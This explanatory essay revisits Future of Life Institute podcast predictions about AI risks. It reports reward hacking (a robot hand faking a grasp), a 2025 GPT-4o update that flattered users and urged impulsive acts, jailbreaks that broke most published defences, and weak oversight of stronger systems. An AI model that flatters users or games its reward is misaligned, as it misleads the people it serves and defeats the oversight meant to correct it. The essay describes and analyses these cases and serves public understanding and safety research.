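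The main alternative is to label files when they are made. Under a standard called Content Credentials, a camera or an AI program attaches a signed record of where a picture or video came from. The record helps only if platforms keep it and show it. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures don't have one.

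Goodfellow's labels were for websites, not files, and researchers have tested similar ones. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) had randomly chosen people install a browser extension that rated news sites. On average, they didn't read noticeably better news or hold fewer false beliefs, although the heaviest readers of unreliable sites may have improved. This counts against labels but not against the rest of Goodfellow's idea, because a spam filter also moves junk mail out of sight.

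Recent influence campaigns support Goodfellow's view that fakery is not only a technological problem. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian operations, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments attracted little notice.

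A video detector would not have caught forged documents or invented journalists. A list of bad websites might not have caught the articles, if the outlets had no record of publishing fakes. Account behaviour, the kind of clue a spam filter uses, exposed these operations. Conn's chain reaction did not follow in either case, but two campaigns that OpenAI caught are weak evidence about those that went undetected.

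The fears in the first two reviews were mostly about news. The third, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes, covered "continuing concerns" about deepfakes, a word that had spread from late 2017 with videos that put one person's face on another's body. The most common victims were women, not politicians. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 such videos online, 96 per cent of them pornography made without the subject's consent. Detection and warnings do little for these victims, because a fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, whether the images are real or AI-made.

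### A telephone assistant that sounds human

The third review also discussed Google Duplex, which raised the question of whether AI callers should identify themselves. Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018 with recorded calls in which it booked a haircut and tried to book a restaurant table, using WaveNet for part of its speech. The people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. After criticism, Google promised to build the feature "with disclosure built-in", in a statement quoted in *No Reservations*, All Turtles' notes to a technology podcast.

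Legislators in some places have since made that promise a legal duty. A California law signed in September 2018 forbids people to use a bot online to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot, though the law probably wouldn't cover a telephone call to a restaurant. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader. It requires companies that make AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. A company such as Google has reason to disclose its use of AI because it has a reputation to protect, but a swindler using a cloned voice will ignore the requirement.

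### Biased systems

Finn's example of unfair machine learning was a self-driving car trained in mostly white communities, which she said would be worse at recognising people of colour when it drove elsewhere. She also said that a system trained on human decisions would inherit human prejudices.

On her first point, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs. Their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, at first reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. The latest version, from October 2024, is titled *Bias Behind the Wheel* and reports no such gap.

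| Group | Share of pedestrians missed, average of eight detectors |
|---|---|
| Light skin | 30.15% |
| Dark skin | 29.71% |
| Adults | 23.75% |
| Children | 43.89% |
| Men, at night | 33.20% |
| Women, at night | 36.57% |

Three of the eight detectors did show a significant difference by skin tone, but they missed light-skinned people more often. The skin-tone labels came from only one of the four data sets and included 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so the average doesn't show that every detector is unbiased in every city. The evidence of a gap for children is much stronger, with a significant difference in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and data set. Li and colleagues think this may be because children take up less of the picture.

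*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found another gap, unrelated to race. In tests using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, detectors were biased against people seen from the side, which is usually the view from a car when someone crosses in front of it. The detector with the fewest misses overall also had the smallest biases. Finn was right that a good average can hide a badly served group, but the current evidence is weak for the group she used as an example.

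Her second point has more recent support. Some developers now want language models to help drive cars, and Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether such models stop for everyone. They had an AI model describe street photographs of pedestrians about to cross, checked and edited the descriptions by hand, and kept 3,157. They then varied only the personal details in each description. Qwen-3, a small Chinese model, stopped 92 per cent of the time when the description gave no gender, 61 per cent for a woman and 10 per cent for a paralysed person. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 95 per cent of the time for people with any disability, and most differences for the much larger GPT-4o were not significant.

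American drivers show bias too. In one study that Yoldas and colleagues cite, Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than white ones for a car to stop. The models could plausibly have inherited bias from drivers, but they don't simply copy it. Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. These results also come from written questions, not from cars on a road.

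### Why nobody can agree what "fair" means

When Mallah asked which remedies were controversial, Finn answered that even the definition of fairness was unclear, and that a developer can't build a fair system without one. A numerical example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a program flags loan applicants as likely to default. Half of the applicants in group A will default, compared with one in five in group B. The program is equally good for both groups in two respects: it flags 80 per cent of those who will default, and 80 per cent of those it flags would default.

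| Out of 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
| Will fail, and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total | 50 | 20 |
| Will repay, but flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good borrowers flagged | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned down as one in group B. No cleverer program can avoid this while keeping both 80 per cent figures, because

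false-positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share caught

where *b* is the proportion of the group who will fail, and precision is the proportion of flagged people who really would. To bring group A down to 5 per cent while still catching 40 of the 50, the program could flag only 2.5 good borrowers per 100 applicants. Its precision for group A would then be 94 per cent, so a flag would mean something different for each group. The conflict disappears only if the groups fail at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

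Researchers had proved results of this kind by 2017, after a public argument over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Finn's remark that fairness has no "one size fits all solution" therefore described the field accurately, and it remains true because no advance in AI can change the arithmetic. The problem mostly doesn't arise in her own example, though, because everyone in the pedestrian test is a pedestrian whom the car should detect. Li and colleagues found that two of the standard fairness measures give identical results there. Equal miss rates are an obvious goal for a car, but for loans, bail or Finn's other example, health insurance, somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

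### Jobs

Goodfellow worried most about employment. He feared that automating jobs done by millions of people would create "very many losers and a small number of winners who really win big". Mallah shared the concern but also hoped AI would take over the drudgery in people's jobs and leave them more time for creative work.

Job losses so far are narrower than Goodfellow feared, and the evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found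 no drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI barely touches, which suggests another cause.

If AI is behind the French and American figures, it is mainly making it harder for beginners to get hired, rather than putting established workers out of work. The drudgery Mallah mentioned may be part of the explanation, because employers often hire beginners to do routine tasks. Goodfellow gave no date, and he was talking about jobs that machines had actually automated, so a small effect by 2026 doesn't refute him. He also feared that a few winners would take most of the gains. Employment figures can't test that, because it depends on who owns the systems and how governments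 tax the profits.

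## What did they say about making AI safe, and about how soon it would matter?

When Goodfellow worried about jobs, he assumed that machines would do the work their owners wanted. Much AI safety research is about machines that do something else. In the December 2016 review, Mallah told the Future of Life Institute that mainstream AI research did not support work on value alignment, the effort to make systems act on what people want. Just over a year later, he and Finn both picked two 2017 papers on that problem, one of which led to the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

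### Learning from human preferences

Finn's table-setting robot has no score to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses a person's choices in place of a score and runs three processes at once.

1. The system acts in a simulated world, at first randomly, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to score higher on an estimated reward function.
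2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call it a tie or skip the pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Its output is the estimated reward function for the first process.

Mallah compared this to a visit to the optometrist, who keeps asking which of two lenses looks better. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score, and the totals for clips A and B turn into a probability:

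P(person prefers A) = e^(total A) ÷ (e^(total A) + e^(total B))

If the totals are 3 for A and 2 for B, the model gives a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose A. Training reduces −log of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 give the same probability. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because they make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

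In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). When OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, but contractors who knew nothing about the method made most of the comparisons for standard robot tasks. On those tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the real score. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system couldn't finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

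### From backflips to ChatGPT

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. Christiano and Leike worked on this paper too. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked answers that the models had written, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion connection strengths, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

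OpenAI (2022) said in its announcement of ChatGPT that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. So Mallah and Finn had picked out a technique that helped turn language models into a mass product, within months of the technique's publication. Neither mentioned language models when discussing it, although Finn gave an AI that holds a conversation as an example of a system with no score.

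### What Finn's guarantee depends on

Finn told Conn that with this method "you can basically guarantee" behaviour you are happy with, if the system succeeds in optimising for your preferences. That condition makes the statement almost true by definition. But the system optimises the reward model, which is an estimate of your preferences from a limited number of choices, not your preferences themselves.

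Researchers already knew of two ways for the estimate to go wrong. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI reported this in June 2017, seven months before the podcast, and fixed it by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. For one test on the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of the human judge and collected all its choices between clips at the start. The reward model learned only part of the game from these early clips, so the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

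People's choices can also differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

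Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. The company released it based on those results and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. This case is stronger evidence against Finn's guarantee than the robot hand, because nobody was looking at a misleading picture, and users still liked the answers of a model that was worse for them.

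A small bias in the choices can become a large one in the model. In a common form of this training, developers add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its best possible score,

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

If a model is equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, and raters choose the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained model agrees 88 per cent of the time.

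Human raters do tend to favor answers that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports on an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. It is less clear how much of the flattery in actual chatbots comes from this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes most earlier evidence as observational and unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

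Some errors are merely silly. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to training, where a reward used for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Further training then spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI took several versions to find the cause, even though the goblins were easy to notice.

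### Treating a reward function as a clue

The other safety paper that Mallah and Finn chose, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), deals with reward functions that people write themselves. It proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, rather than as a definition of it. FLI helped fund the paper, so Mallah was again praising work connected to his employer.

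In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. Her written reward therefore has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward that worked well where she tested it. In symbols,

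P(written reward, given the true one) ∝ e^(*k* × true score on the test maps)

where the true score is how well the robot does by Alice's real wishes when it follows her written reward, and *k* is larger for a more careful designer. Now take two guesses about what she really wants. They agree on everything except lava, to which one gives 0 points and the other −10. Since the test maps have no lava, both guesses give the same true score, so Alice's written reward does nothing to make one more likely than the other.

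The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava is worth 8 points under the first guess and −2 under the second, while a detour is worth 6 under both. The robot compares −2 with 6 and takes the detour, without needing to be told that lava is dangerous.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps, where it greatly reduced the number of robots that ended up in lava. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector, although less well if a program had first sorted each square into one of the familiar types of ground. They acknowledged that the same caution makes a robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", and that the calculation is slow in a complicated world because it requires solving a planning problem many times.

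Most follow-up work came from the same circle of researchers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had the robot ask the designer questions to narrow down the possibilities, and later papers tried related ideas on simulated robots and cars. Researchers still cite the method, as in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), but it never became a standard way to train commercial systems. Researchers have applied similar caution to language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Krueger, a guest on the 2018 review, and his colleagues trained several reward models and scored each answer by its lowest rating.

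### Judging work that is too hard to judge

Learning from human preferences stops working when people can't tell which of two answers is better. The Future of Life Institute's notes for the third January review list three 2018 papers on this problem, each with a different proposal.

Christiano made the first proposal, amplification. Mallah had compared AlphaZero to it in the Future of Life Institute transcript of January 2018. AlphaZero's network learns to produce immediately the move that a long search would find. In Christiano's scheme, a person takes the place of the search by splitting a hard question into easier ones, giving these to copies of an AI system, and combining the answers. The system is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, and the next round starts with this more capable system.

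The comparison with Go explains how a system could learn to do better than its teacher, but it leaves out an important difference. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which corrects the network's bad guesses. Nothing similar corrects a bad answer to a question about economic policy, so mistakes in one round could pass into the next.

OpenAI's paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* tested amplification only on small problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. In 2021 OpenAI used a related idea to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and people could check each step without reading the book.

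The second proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. It should help if lies are harder to defend than the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people answered questions about a story that only the debating models could read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But the models' advantage was access to the text, and a judge may find it harder to follow a debater whose advantage is intelligence.

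*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which FLI's president Max Tegmark co-wrote, estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to win about ten games out of eleven. The weaker system succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the three other games tested. Even debate failed too often to be relied on alone.

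The third proposal has been used the most. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Krueger also co-wrote, built on learning from human preferences. It proposed that people train AI systems to help them judge the work of more capable systems, which would in turn help them judge still more capable ones. Learning from human preferences is now ordinary practice, as InstructGPT shows. OpenAI tested the use of AI assistance in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where a model wrote criticisms of computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. The flattery of 2025 and the goblins of 2026 suggest that developers still have trouble training models on human preferences, even for answers that people can easily read.

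For 2018, Mallah hoped that new grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would produce useful safety research of this kind. In the December 2017 review, Tegmark said that short-term safety problems now had "quite a bit of funding", while research on the safety of superintelligence had almost none. FLI gave about $2 million to ten projects. Owain Evans at Oxford studied how to split up hard questions, as amplification requires. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford worked on robots that learn what people want, partly by asking them to compare options. The Anh Han at Teesside University modelled when companies racing to build AI would keep safety agreements.

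The grants did lead to published papers, which was the more modest part of what Mallah hoped for. None of those papers has been nearly as influential as the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which came from two company laboratories, but that is a demanding comparison for a programme that paid roughly $200,000 per project.

### Systems that are easy to fool

Goodfellow saw a link between AI safety and the security of machine learning, which he had raised in the first review. He told Conn that a network can classify an image as a school bus when a person sees a panda. Earlier work had produced such inputs, called adversarial examples, by altering the data going into the network, but in 2016 researchers did it with physical objects seen through a camera. He was pleased that people were studying adversarial examples because they offered "a concrete path to study some of the really hard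 AI control problems" that he expected to become more important.

Researchers have not solved the problem. In a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the best defended network correctly classified about 94 per cent of a standard collection of small photographs under normal conditions and 74 per cent under attack. They estimated that people would get about 90 per cent of the altered pictures right. Strong general ability doesn't protect a system either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program with a design similar to AlphaZero's, even though human amateurs could beat the program that did this.

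Language models have the same weakness, since a determined user can often get past the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Many of these defences had stopped almost all attacks in their original tests. But attacks now take longer in some areas. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that getting past those for biological weapons took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

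Goodfellow chose a good research subject, because anyone can measure whether an attack works. Researchers have mainly learned from these measurements to distrust a defence until somebody has seriously tried to break it.

### Where the line is

Mallah's own worry at the end of the first review was how quickly systems were becoming more general. He asked at what point developers should have to "strictly implement" all of the roughly 200 safety techniques that researchers could list. He didn't think AI had reached that point. That seems right for January 2017, when the most impressive system they discussed could only play Go.

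Leading companies have since set their own thresholds, but for particular dangers instead of generality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level needs them during development. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biology. By the companies' own standards, AI crossed some of these thresholds about eight years after Mallah asked his question.

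Nobody requires all the known safety techniques at once. Each threshold brings its own set of measures, and the companies that set the thresholds can change them. A model could also become more general, which was Mallah's worry, without crossing any of them.

### Eight years or fifty

The urgency of making AI safe depended on when human-level AI would arrive. In the December 2016 review, Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute that if it were eight years away, "I think we should be freaking out right now". He thought most people expected it in thirty or fifty years, which felt comfortable. He had judged the mood well, since AI researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 45 years.

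Human-level AI had not arrived by December 2024, though Aguirre had not predicted that it would arrive in eight years. The evaluation group METR estimated that o1, which OpenAI released in full that month, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. Such models could pass difficult exams but could not do most people's jobs from start to finish. Two years later, the best models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

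Some later forecasts are much closer to Aguirre's alarming case than to his comfortable one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human researchers during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year, about eleven years after Aguirre's remark. The forecast relies largely on extrapolating how fast AI has improved at writing code, which is weak evidence for so large a claim, and some of its authors expected events to take longer.

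By the December 2017 review, Aguirre said he was a little nervous because the expected dates "seemed to be getting shorter and shorter". A year earlier, he had guessed that it might take five years, or fifteen, but "probably not fifty years", before a robot could simply replace a person in most industrial and manufacturing jobs. Five years proved too soon, and the fifteen-year date is December 2031.
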